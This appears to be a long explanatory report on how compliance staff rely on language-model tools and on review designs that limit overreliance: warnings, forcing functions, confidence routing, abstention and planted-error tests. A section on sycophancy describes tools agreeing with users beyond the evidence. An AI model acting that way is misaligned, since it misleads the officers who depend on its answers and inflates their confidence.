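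The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect on editing. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants for rushing, entering gibberish or being unable to engage properly because of software delays. The measure of reliance also counts changed words, whether or not the changes were improvements. Deleting the only false sentence from a 300-word draft would barely change the score, although a compliance team would want that edit most. Nobody graded the finished texts, so people may have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without rewriting more.

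The list of omissions also depends on how well the software extracts claims. In tests on two existing datasets, it recovered 62 and 88 percent of the listed claims. The 62 percent figure may understate its performance, because another language model had written the claims in that dataset. An officer who saw no omissions listed could still be missing a duty, either because the software overlooked it or because it was in a document nobody had supplied.

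### When another model reads the explanation

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges and found that their confidence in wrong judgements rose as they received more information. Because the judges were models, the study is only indirect evidence about whether explanations mislead compliance officers. It is more relevant to tools in which a second model checks the first one's answer.

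The judges estimated how inaccurate a program's forecasts of a household's electricity use were. When their estimates were wrong, their confidence averaged 3.46 out of 5 with only basic data and 3.90 when they also had statistics about the forecast and a written explanation. The explanation accounts for little of this rise. Across all estimates, adding the statistics raised average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding the explanation raised it only to 3.92, which was not a significant increase, and didn't make the estimates significantly more accurate.

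In another test, the researchers gave the judges an explanation written for a different week's forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one. The increase with the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, but it did not differ significantly from the increase with the right one.

The most worrying result came when the researchers fed the forecasting program corrupted data and asked the judges whether its forecasts were reliable. The judges flagged 30 percent of the bad forecasts when they had no explanation and only 15 percent when they had one. The explanations described how the program had used the corrupted data, and Lukassen and colleagues suggest this made the forecasts seem reasonable.

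A judge model in a compliance tool could make a similar mistake if it read a coherent explanation based on incomplete passages. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are old models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. A vendor can test its judge by running it on the same marked answers with and without the first model's explanation.

### Fluency, politeness and the first person

The effect of fluency is hard to isolate because language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Satisfaction with a tool is a poor guide to its accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people using an LLM-based search tool reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

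Politeness may make users less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found this effect in a 2025 experiment, covered in the same review, in which participants took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones. One quiz isn't enough reason for a compliance team to choose a tool because it is polite, but the team also has no good reason to assume that a polite tool is more dangerous.

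A first-person voice can make software seem more human, which earlier research has linked to higher trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided human-like language in their maze studies for this reason. In the earlier experiment on hedges, "I'm not sure" made people more cautious, but the phrase combines the first person with an expression of doubt, so the result can't show how people react to a confident first-person sentence such as "I have reviewed the policy and found no gaps". That sentence might also raise trust by suggesting a thorough review that may not have taken place.

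### When the tool agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence warrants. Virgolin and colleagues used scripted objections to test whether compliance assistants keep their answers under pressure. How a tool's agreement affects the user's trust is a separate question.

In a study by Ding and colleagues, people rated answers to political questions 0.31 points higher than other answers. After reading the questions, the researchers suggested that people often phrased them to fit their own views and therefore got answers they liked. If so, people trusted the answers more because they agreed with them, not because the answers were more accurate. But the researchers didn't vary agreement directly, so political answers may have earned higher ratings for some other reason.

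Users can also become more confident when a tool repeats its answer. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, people answered their questions a second time after trying follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for sources or telling it that it was wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is weak evidence that the answer was right.

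How much a tool's agreement should count depends on how likely the tool was to agree anyway. Suppose an officer is 70 percent sure that her firm is exempt from a duty. She asks a neutral question, and the tool answers "exempt" 90 percent of the time when a firm is exempt and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. If it answers "exempt", the chance that she is right rises to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95

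Now suppose she writes "I think we're exempt, is that right?" and the tool leans towards her view. It agrees 98 percent of the time when she is right and 60 percent of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement then raises the chance that she is right only to

(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.79

The two answers may look identical, so she could easily feel 95 percent sure when she should be 79 percent sure. She can avoid much of this problem by asking whether the exemption applies without saying what she thinks. If she has already given her opinion and the tool disagrees despite its bias, she should take that seriously. With these figures, the chance that she is right then falls to about 10 percent. The same answer to a neutral question would lower it to about 21 percent.

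## How compliance professionals rely on these tools at work

Most of the experiments described so far tested members of the public on short questions with little at stake. There is less research on people who review documents for a living, or on students doing similar work, and the results are mixed. Reviewers often keep what a tool has written, but experienced auditors sometimes discount good advice because AI helped produce it.

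### What professionals say they do

*Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (Hu, Yao and Lu, 2025) reports on interviews about the compliance risks of using language models. The 24 participants, recruited in 2024, were professionals from law, healthcare, technology and other fields with at least three years' experience. They worried about leaking confidential information, infringing copyright and passing on inaccurate output. To protect confidential information, they deleted names, altered details and kept their prompts vague. To guard against errors, they treated every output as an unverified draft. One analyst complained that this only added to the "auditing" workload.

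Altering the prompt can also make the answer less reliable. Suppose an officer at the firm of forty people leaves out the firm's size to keep it anonymous. The tool may then give an answer that fits a typical firm but omits the exemption for small firms that applies to hers. This problem is likely, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether altered prompts produced worse answers.

A corporate lawyer told the researchers that the company had no formal AI policy, which left staff in a "gray area". People therefore devised several of the safeguards themselves. The study also relies on self-reports, and professionals who say they check everything may be describing what they intend to do rather than what they do.

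*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 ordinary users of ChatGPT and similar tools, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds had noticed hallucinations. Asked how these had affected their trust, 49 percent reported no change and 31 percent a significant loss. Only 11 percent described consciously adjusting their trust to the situation. One of them trusted the tool completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

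This participant's trust is not calibrated in Lee and See's sense, because the importance of a question doesn't change how often the tool is right. But using importance to decide what to check is close to the rule that follows from the earlier cost calculation. The rule works only if people can recognise an important question in advance, and a question that looks routine may determine whether the firm has to report something to a regulator.

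The same paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The 24 professionals may really be more careful than those employees, since the researchers looked for people under heavy compliance pressure, but nobody observed either group at work.

### An assistant for reviewing court files

The closest thing to a performance test of compliance review comes from debt collection cases in California. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment. Before the court grants it, staff must check that the file meets legal requirements, such as evidence that the debt is not too old to sue over.

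In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for this review using GPT-4.1. It marks whether each requirement is satisfied and quotes the evidence from the file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each.

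Students who had the assistant judged the requirements more accurately, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and spent about 26 percent less time on each. Their confidence rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. The table covers five of the seven requirements, based on 217 reviews in each group. The number of defects found is calculated from the rates that Worledge and colleagues report.

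| Requirement | Students alone, correct (%) | Assistant alone, correct (%) | Students with assistant, correct (%) | Defects found without assistant | Defects found with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78 | 86 | 88 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 94 | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Debtor's address | 86 | 89 | 91 | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
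| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87 | 92 | 92 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Request matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 90 | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the last payment date, students working alone wrongly rejected about 44 sound files, while those with the assistant wrongly rejected about 24 and found only two more defects. On the debtor's address and the balance, students with the assistant found slightly fewer defects, though differences of one or two files could easily be chance.

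The last row shows that accuracy can stay the same while the types of errors change a lot. Both groups were right 90 percent of the time, but students with the assistant found seven more defects and wrongly rejected about six more sound files. A compliance team that worries more about missed defects than false alarms would consider that a clear improvement.

Worledge and colleagues don't report separately what students did when the assistant was wrong. On the last payment date, the assistant was wrong in about 30 of the 217 reviews, and students using it were wrong in about 26. They may have corrected about four of its errors and accepted the rest, or corrected more and overruled it on some files where it was right. On the balance and the chain of ownership, their accuracy matched the assistant's, as it would have if they had copied every recommendation. The results therefore show that the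 assistant helped, but not that students were good at catching its mistakes.

Experienced court staff might catch more of those mistakes, or they might gain less from the assistant because they need less help. They also work faster, sometimes with only about four minutes per case. The experiment lasted four hours, and Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court before deploying the tool permanently.

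### Keeping what the tool wrote

The court assistant gave a yes or no on each requirement. Other tools draft whole findings, which reviewers may accept almost unchanged. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, spending 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. The AI suggested ways to make the chatbot fail, classified any resulting failure and drafted a report on it.

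With AI help, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. When the AI flagged a failure, the students chose the same category for it in 264 of 275 cases. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. The median report had 52 words with AI help and 16 without, so a reader who judged effort by length would have thought the students put more effort into the AI-assisted reports, when they put in less.

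Such close agreement would be fine if the AI's classifications were right, but there is some reason to doubt them. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, whereas Park and colleagues counted only 51 successful attempts. The two figures may measure somewhat different things, but some students also complained that the AI reported harmless conversations as failures.

In a class exercise on audits, AI helped students find problems they would have missed, but one student felt more connected to the reports written without it and admitted to not thinking much about the others. A firm that uses a tool to draft findings could likewise find more problems but think less about each one. Most of the students had no experience of such audits and were only doing an exercise, so a compliance officer who has to sign a report would probably edit more than they did.

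### When auditors discount good advice

Financial auditors are trained to be sceptical, and experiments suggest that they can be too sceptical of AI. In *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, auditors relied less on contradictory evidence when it was labelled as coming from an AI system than when the same evidence was labelled as coming from a human specialist, according to Holmstrom and Peters in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*

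Part of the reason may be that AI threatens their sense of competence. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments in which Peecher, Pietsch, Stirnkorb and Yamoah tested this with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Before working on an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. The case included good advice that drew heavily on an AI system. Auditors who had written about a weakness were more likely to discount this advice severely. The second experiment added a neutral comparison group, who wrote about their commute.

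The advice in these experiments came from specialists who used AI, not directly from a chatbot. According to the abstract of the working paper *Coping with changing skill requirements*, auditors who had not written about their strengths thought less of specialists who relied more on AI, and of their advice. A compliance officer who tells a colleague that a tool helped with a memo may get a similar reaction, even if the memo is good.

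Writing about their strengths gives auditors no information about whether an AI system is accurate. If the exercise changes how much they rely on the system, their reluctance can't be based entirely on the system's record. Accepting more advice was an improvement in the experiment because the advice was good. To find out whether the exercise improves auditors' judgement or simply makes them more accepting, researchers would also have to give them bad advice.

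Yamoah (2026) cites a survey by the audit software company Caseware in which 88 percent of auditors thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgement. Yamoah argues that a threat to professional identity explains auditors' resistance better than fear of technology or reasonable doubts about immature tools. The experiments support identity threat as one cause, but they don't rule out the others. Some of the commercial legal tools described earlier answered only about 60 percent of state law questions correctly, so an auditor would have had good reason to distrust them.

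Auditors don't discount all automated advice equally. Ulla and Commerford compared systems that keep learning from new data with systems that stay fixed in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*. Experienced auditors evaluating a patent relied more on the learning system, especially when the patent's value was very uncertain, according to Gies Business' *Study* (2025). The experiments did not involve language models, but they suggest that staff may trust a compliance tool more if the vendor describes it as learning from new data, even though that description is not evidence that the tool answers their questions correctly.

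Teachers in one experiment deferred too much to AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the more than 1,300 participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. The teachers were reviewing a finished decision, while the auditors had to weigh new evidence that contradicted what they had been told. That difference might explain the opposite results, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

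### What surveys show about checking

Surveys cover far more compliance staff than the experiments do, but they mostly record what people say about their firms. In the Compliance Week and konaAI survey of 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders, 83 percent said their organisations used AI. Only about a quarter described their governance as strong, while a third called it moderate and a quarter limited. About 30 percent of compliance teams did not yet use AI themselves. Gonzalez reports in *Inside the Mind of the CCO* that nearly all the compliance professionals in another Compliance Week survey used it in their daily tasks. Differences in the respondents and the wording of the questions could explain most of that gap.

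Financial firms seem more likely to have people review AI output than to test it formally. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) reports a survey of 261 people drawn from its clients and the members of a compliance association. Sixty percent of firms had people review AI outputs on an ongoing basis, while 38 percent had a formal program to test or validate them. Eighty-one percent of respondents believed their oversight matched the risk, but only 51 percent were confident they could quickly produce documents to prove it.

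In CUBE's *Compliance and risk teams are handling regulatory change faster* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 senior practitioners, 57 percent did not yet trust AI outputs for critical decisions, while 10 percent let AI act autonomously in compliance and risk work. CUBE and konaAI both sell compliance software, so they have an interest in presenting AI as popular but in need of better tools.

Hodge (November 2026) writes in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that teams which skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams which don't. The same ratio could arise even if checking had no effect, so it doesn't prove that skipping checks leads to fines.

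Suppose 200 firms have well-staffed compliance departments and 200 have overstretched ones. Most of the well-staffed departments check their AI outputs, and most of the overstretched ones don't. Regulators fine 5 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, and within each group the rate is the same for firms that check and firms that don't.

| Department | Firms that check | Of these, fined | Firms that skip checks | Of these, fined |
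|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed | 180 | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Overstretched | 20 | 4 | 180 | 36 |
| Total | 200 | 13 | 200 | 37 |

Firms that skip checks are 2.8 times as likely to have been fined, but a shortage of staff causes both the skipped checks and the fines. Among firms with similar staffing, checking makes no difference to the likelihood of a fine.

A recent fine may also concern conduct from before the firm adopted AI, because investigations often take years. Respondents who admit to skipping checks may be more willing to admit to fines, too. The ratio doesn't show how common fines are, since 3 percent against 1 percent and 60 percent against 20 percent both give a ratio of three. Stronger evidence would compare similar firms and count only fines for errors in AI-assisted work.

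Skipping checks is still unsafe. There are good reasons to think that unchecked errors sometimes reach regulators, though this correlation adds little evidence for that.

### Too little time to review

Review can be weak even without AI. Worledge and colleagues found that six of 100 randomly sampled requests for default judgment had major defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had not rejected any of the 100 on the requirements the researchers examined. Its attorneys have a few minutes per case to verify about a dozen requirements. Students working without the assistant rejected many more defective files, but they had a checklist as well as more time, so the difference can't be attributed to haste alone.

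Automation makes this worse when it produces work faster than people can review it. In October 2026, US regulators fined Bank of America $1.2 billion over failures in its monitoring of suspicious transactions. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes a backlog of 200,000 alerts in 2024 with no investigator assigned. The system also released payments automatically if they matched an alert that an analyst had dismissed as a false alarm, so it could repeat one analyst's mistake indefinitely without anyone checking. The bank's system followed fixed rules and was not a language model, but a compliance tool that reuses approved answers could fail in the same way.

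Checking also takes a lot of time when firms do it. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* (2026) reports on a survey of 270 chief financial officers, who estimated that their teams spent 26 percent of the week verifying or correcting AI output. The survey was run by Datarails, which sells finance software. If the figure is even roughly right, managers who bought AI to save time will be tempted to cut the checking first.

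### Long runs of good answers

A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong has some reason to check less carefully. Most of the classic examples of people who stopped watching a reliable machine, such as the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, come from shipping and aviation. No study has followed compliance staff long enough to show whether their checking declines in the same way.

A compliance officer may trust a tool too much because she hasn't noticed its errors. Suppose 5 percent of a tool's answers are wrong, and an officer who reads them without looking anything up notices one error in five. She will notice an error in about 1 percent of answers, so the chance that she notices none in 100 answers is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent. In that case the tool will still have made about four errors, but she will have reason to think it makes almost none.

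Better tools create a related problem, because a reviewer following her best policy catches a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In the earlier signal-detection example, the tool was right 90 percent of the time, and accepting a wrong answer was five times as bad as rejecting a right one. Under her best policy, the reviewer caught about seven errors in ten. If the tool improves to 99 percent and her skill stays the same, she catches only about two in ten, because catching more would mean rejecting too many right answers.

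The firm is still better off with the better tool, because about eight errors in 1,000 answers get past her, compared with about 29 in the first case. But human review now contributes very little to that result, so a firm that tells its regulator that a person reviews every output is describing a much weaker safeguard than before. The share of errors a check catches, *d* in the earlier cost formula, can therefore vary for the same reviewer. These figures apply to someone who judges answers only by reading them. She can do much better if she opens the source each time, because it gives her new evidence.

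### Reviewing someone else's work

People also question work less when they didn't produce it. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors used a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of the auditors who had developed the analysis themselves, 54 percent decided that it called for more work and took the matter to their boss or the company's management, compared with 26 percent of those who had inherited it.

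An officer who receives a tool's draft is in much the same position as the second group, even though the analysis in that case didn't come from AI. She hasn't gone through the evidence, so she has had fewer chances to notice something odd. A first draft can also influence what people write later. Several students in the chatbot study said that after using the AI's suggestions, they began writing their own in the same style or felt that the examples had limited their thinking. The influence wasn't all bad, since their own attempts succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9 percent) than in the other one (4.4 percent).

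Omissions are the hardest errors to notice in a draft. In the event-planning experiment described earlier, people who asked for the AI's plan were half as likely to include the step it had left out.

The court assistant avoided part of this problem because its users had to make a decision on each item in a fixed list of requirements. It could still miss evidence, because the files averaged about 55 pages and it retrieved only four or ten of them for each question. A student who checked the quoted passage would confirm that it was real, but would not see a contradictory figure on a page the assistant had not retrieved.

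### Losing practice

A reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake, and people usually learn it by doing the work. If a tool takes over the work, experienced staff may get out of practice and new staff may never learn the subject.

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*, reports on a study of endoscopists who had used AI to help find abnormalities during colonoscopies and detected fewer once it was no longer available. Finding a growth on a moving image is a perceptual skill that may fade faster than knowledge of a regulation. A compliance officer who stops reading rules might keep her general understanding for years but quickly lose track of recent amendments. A tool with outdated documents is also most likely to be wrong about those amendments.

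Accounting researchers have worried about professionals' reliance on these tools since an earlier generation of expert systems. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, build on a theory about when professionals come to rely on such systems and how that reliance affects them. Seethamraju and Hecimovic used the same theory in a qualitative study of loss of skill, complacency and an "illusion of competence" in audit firms. The firms appeared ready to manage these risks by introducing AI tools gradually and training junior auditors, but researchers would need to test the auditors' unaided work to learn whether these plans succeed.

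Holmstrom and Peters suspect that using AI for one task could harm auditors' later work on tasks that don't involve it. They propose an experiment in which auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt a generative AI tool to do it. They would then measure the auditors' motivation and quality of judgement on a later task. They predict that both will be lower among auditors who used the tool, because handing over the work leaves people with less control and less sense of competence. They have published the design but no results.

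Compliance departments have probably not seen much skill loss yet. In the Compliance Week and konaAI survey, about half of teams had been using AI for a year or less, and only 5 percent for more than two years. Most people now reviewing these tools' answers learned the rules without AI.

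## Design choices that support appropriate reliance

Telling staff to be careful is rarely enough to make them catch a tool's errors. A firm can also change how the tool presents its answers, what users must do before they accept one, and which answers a second person checks. Several of these changes lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but often because they accept fewer answers overall.

### Warnings

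The easiest design to implement is a standing notice that the tool can be wrong. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for those who didn't. But both groups gave the advice little weight, so there was little trust for the notice to reduce. It might have more effect on people who trust a tool too much.

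Long training doesn't fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Because every physician was trained, the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

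*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a disclaimer with two designs that take more effort to read. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. After giving each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise it. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw advice with the model's low-probability words highlighted in red or pink. The last group's advice implied the answer without stating it, for example by leaving out the final step of a calculation.

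The table covers logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice shown | Followed right advice (%) | Resisted wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 44 |
| With disclaimer | 71 | 56 |
| With highlighted words | 52 | 62 |
| With implied answer | 58 | 63 |

People resisted wrong advice more often with all three designs, although the disclaimer's effect was borderline. Highlighting and implied answers may also have led them to reject more right advice, but those differences could be due to chance. The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed on the logic questions. This was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of that ratio, so it needs to be replicated. None of the designs significantly changed how many logic questions people finally got right.

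The trade-off matters more when a tool is usually right. The reviewer in the earlier example disagrees with the tool on 28 questions; the tool is right on 20 and she is right on eight. If she reacted like these participants, highlighting would lead her to keep about 1.4 more of her own right answers than plain advice would, but also to reject about 2.8 more of the tool's. Highlighting would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

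Implied answers also nearly doubled the relative time people spent on advice about the jars. The disclaimer took almost no extra time, but each participant saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it when it appears on every answer. They also found that people's confidence on the logic questions rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

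### Descriptions of where a tool fails

A warning can instead name the kind of question the tool tends to get wrong. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence for general warnings and called these targeted descriptions promising. Their main example is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), an experiment in which 225 people identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the answers along with notes on the ten of 30 items that belonged to types the AI often got wrong. A note might give the AI's accuracy on that type as 20 percent.

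On the review and bird tasks, people who saw the notes did better than people working alone, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better than that of people who saw the AI's answers without notes. On the satellite images, where people were already about 90 percent accurate unaided, the groups did not clearly differ. The review credits the notes with improvements in all three tasks, which goes further than these results support.

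The notes clearly helped people correct the AI on only one of the six difficult types, a pair of similar woodpeckers. More consistently, people who saw notes relied more on the AI for items without one. That is safe only if the tool is reliable wherever it shows no note. On one type of review, a note that the AI was right 20 percent of the time didn't help people, although they could have chosen the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the notes didn't make it clear enough what to do.

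A compliance tool's reliability note should include an action for the user to take. It might read: "In our tests, this tool missed the small-firm exemption in 12 of 40 questions. Read the definitions chapter before you use this answer." To write such notes, a team has to test the tool on each type of question and repeat the tests when the model or the rules change. The team should also keep the notes few and short, because people stop reading alerts that appear constantly.

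### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt users before they can accept an answer by habit. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it. People either made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, saw the suggestion only if they clicked on it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

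When the AI was wrong, people chose its ingredient 48 percent of the time with a forcing design and 64 percent of the time when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. On those questions, the forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, still below the 49 percent among people with no AI. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing designs did not improve accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not support preferring deciding first over a delay. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones.

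Forcing designs do not always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) reports the test closest to compliance work, in which 34 employees answered eight questions about a company's personnel policies. For each question, they had the policy document and a suggested answer from an older language model. Half the suggestions were hallucinated. On half the questions, one group wrote their own answer first, another read the document first, and a third saw highlights on passages that resembled the suggestion.

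None of the designs significantly reduced the harm from hallucinated suggestions, though the study was small and could have missed a moderate effect. Most people noticed the bad suggestions without help, since they used only 13 percent of the bad ones and 92 percent of the good ones. But some people combined a wrong suggestion with a correct answer. One person told an employee they could use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking, then explained how to book with a personal card.

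Writing an answer first also takes effort, and one participant pointed out that editing someone else's work is easier. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend forcing users to answer first only when the tool's confidence is low. A compliance team could reduce the effort further by asking the officer for only "applies" or "does not apply" before showing her the tool's answer. Her first answers would also let the team calculate how often she switches to the tool's answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

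### Checking the doubtful answers first

Routing by confidence means setting an answer's level of review according to its confidence score. In the earlier example, the 70 answers with higher confidence contain two errors, and the 30 with lower confidence contain eight. Checking an answer costs €40 and catches 80 percent of errors, and each wrong answer that someone uses costs €1,000.

As calculated earlier, checking only the lower group then costs a total of €4,800, compared with €6,000 for checking everything. But when an error costs €20,000, the officer should check everything, because the total is then €44,000, compared with €73,200 for checking only the lower group.

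Even then, confidence can determine who checks each answer. The specialist in the earlier example charges €300 an answer and catches 95 percent of errors. If she checks the lower group and the officer checks the higher one, the total falls to €27,800, also less than the €40,000 for sending everything to her.

The saving depends on how many of the errors are among the 30 answers labelled doubtful. The next table varies that number, keeping the total at ten errors and returning to a loss of €1,000.

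| Errors among the 30 doubtful answers | Total cost of checking only those |
|---|---|
| 8 | €4,800 |
| 7 | €5,600 |
| 6 | €6,400 |
| 3 (labels no better than chance) | €8,800 |

Checking everything costs €6,000, so routing is cheaper only if the lower group contains at least seven of the ten errors. If a software fault swapped the two labels, the officer would check the 70 better answers and skip the 30 worse ones. This would cost €11,200, more than checking nothing.

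To detect bad labels, a team needs to check a random sample of the answers labelled safe, in addition to the answers it already checks. A simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the benefit for payments in the American food assistance programme. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met the error target if the AI flagged all detectable errors, and 17 met it if the AI flagged 60 percent of them. When people also carried out ordinary reviews, the number fell only from 27 to 25.

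The sample must be large enough to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose a team with many answers re-checks 60 from the higher group each quarter and investigates if it finds four or more errors. If the group's error rate has risen from 3 to 10 percent, the team has an 86 percent chance of noticing. If the rate is still 3 percent, the chance of a false alarm is about one in ten.

### Making every check cheaper

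Making checks cheaper can save more than improving the confidence score. Suppose quoting each condition next to the relevant fact about the firm cuts the cost of a check from €40 to €10, as in the earlier example. At a loss of €1,000 per error, checking all 100 answers then costs €3,000 in total, compared with €3,900 for checking only the lower-confidence group. If checks still cost €40, checking only that group would cost €3,200 in total, even if a better score placed all ten errors in it.

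The evidence for such displays is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, real sources and visible maze paths reduced over-reliance, but PaperTrail's links between claims and evidence lowered trust without making people edit more. A quotation can also mislead if the model changes a word, so software should compare every quotation with the official text and flag any difference.

Version dates and jurisdiction labels show whether a quoted rule is outdated or from the wrong country, which the quotation alone can't reveal. The software should copy these labels from the document's records, because a model that writes its own labels can invent them. A useful version label gives the date the text took effect and the date someone last checked for amendments. The team can also restrict the search to the laws that govern the firm, but the search will miss relevant laws if someone forgets that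 the firm has a branch abroad.

### Letting the tool decline

A tool can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it lacks enough evidence or confidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which users asked AI-generated customer profiles questions that the profiles' data couldn't answer. Explicit statements that no source data existed changed the users' behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that an organisation's assistant would show such statements unprompted, so a compliance team should test for this before buying a tool.

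If the tool abstains on the 30 doubtful questions, it withholds 22 right answers along with eight wrong ones. Suppose the officer then answers all 30 herself at €100 each and gets 1 percent wrong, as in the earlier comparison. With *L* as the loss from a wrong answer, this costs €3,000 + 0.3*L*, whereas checking the tool's 30 answers costs €1,200 + 1.6*L*. Abstaining is better once *L* is above about €1,400. If the questions are also hard for her and she gets 3 percent wrong, the threshold is about €2,600.

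If the tool refuses to answer with the message "No relevant rule found", an officer could easily read it as "No rule applies". A safer message lists the documents the tool searched, with their dates, and makes clear that the question remains open.

### Searching separately for omissions

None of the designs so far reliably reveals a duty the tool has missed. Omissions may also be more common than hallucinations. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which the omission rate was 3.45 percent and the hallucination rate was 1.47 percent.

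Using several models catches more errors than using one but still misses some omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so a second search should use a different model or, better, a different method. A second search also produces more comments to check. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the others were false alarms.

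A compliance team can check the tool's list of duties for omissions by having an officer make her own list from the rulebook without looking at the tool's. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many duties both missed. Suppose the tool lists 40 duties and the officer 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The officer found 24 of the tool's 40, or 60 percent. If her 30 are also 60 percent of all the duties, there are about 50 in total. The combined list has 46, so about four are probably still missing.

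This estimate assumes that the two searches miss duties independently. If both tend to miss the same obscure exemptions, the true number is higher. The officer's search also uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save, so it makes most sense for work the firm will reuse, such as a list of duties that supports several years of reviews.

### Testing the reviewers

A team can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the tool's outputs. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, though the true rate could reasonably be from 56 to 94 percent. This costs less than asking an expert to look for real errors, because the team already knows which outputs contain the planted ones.

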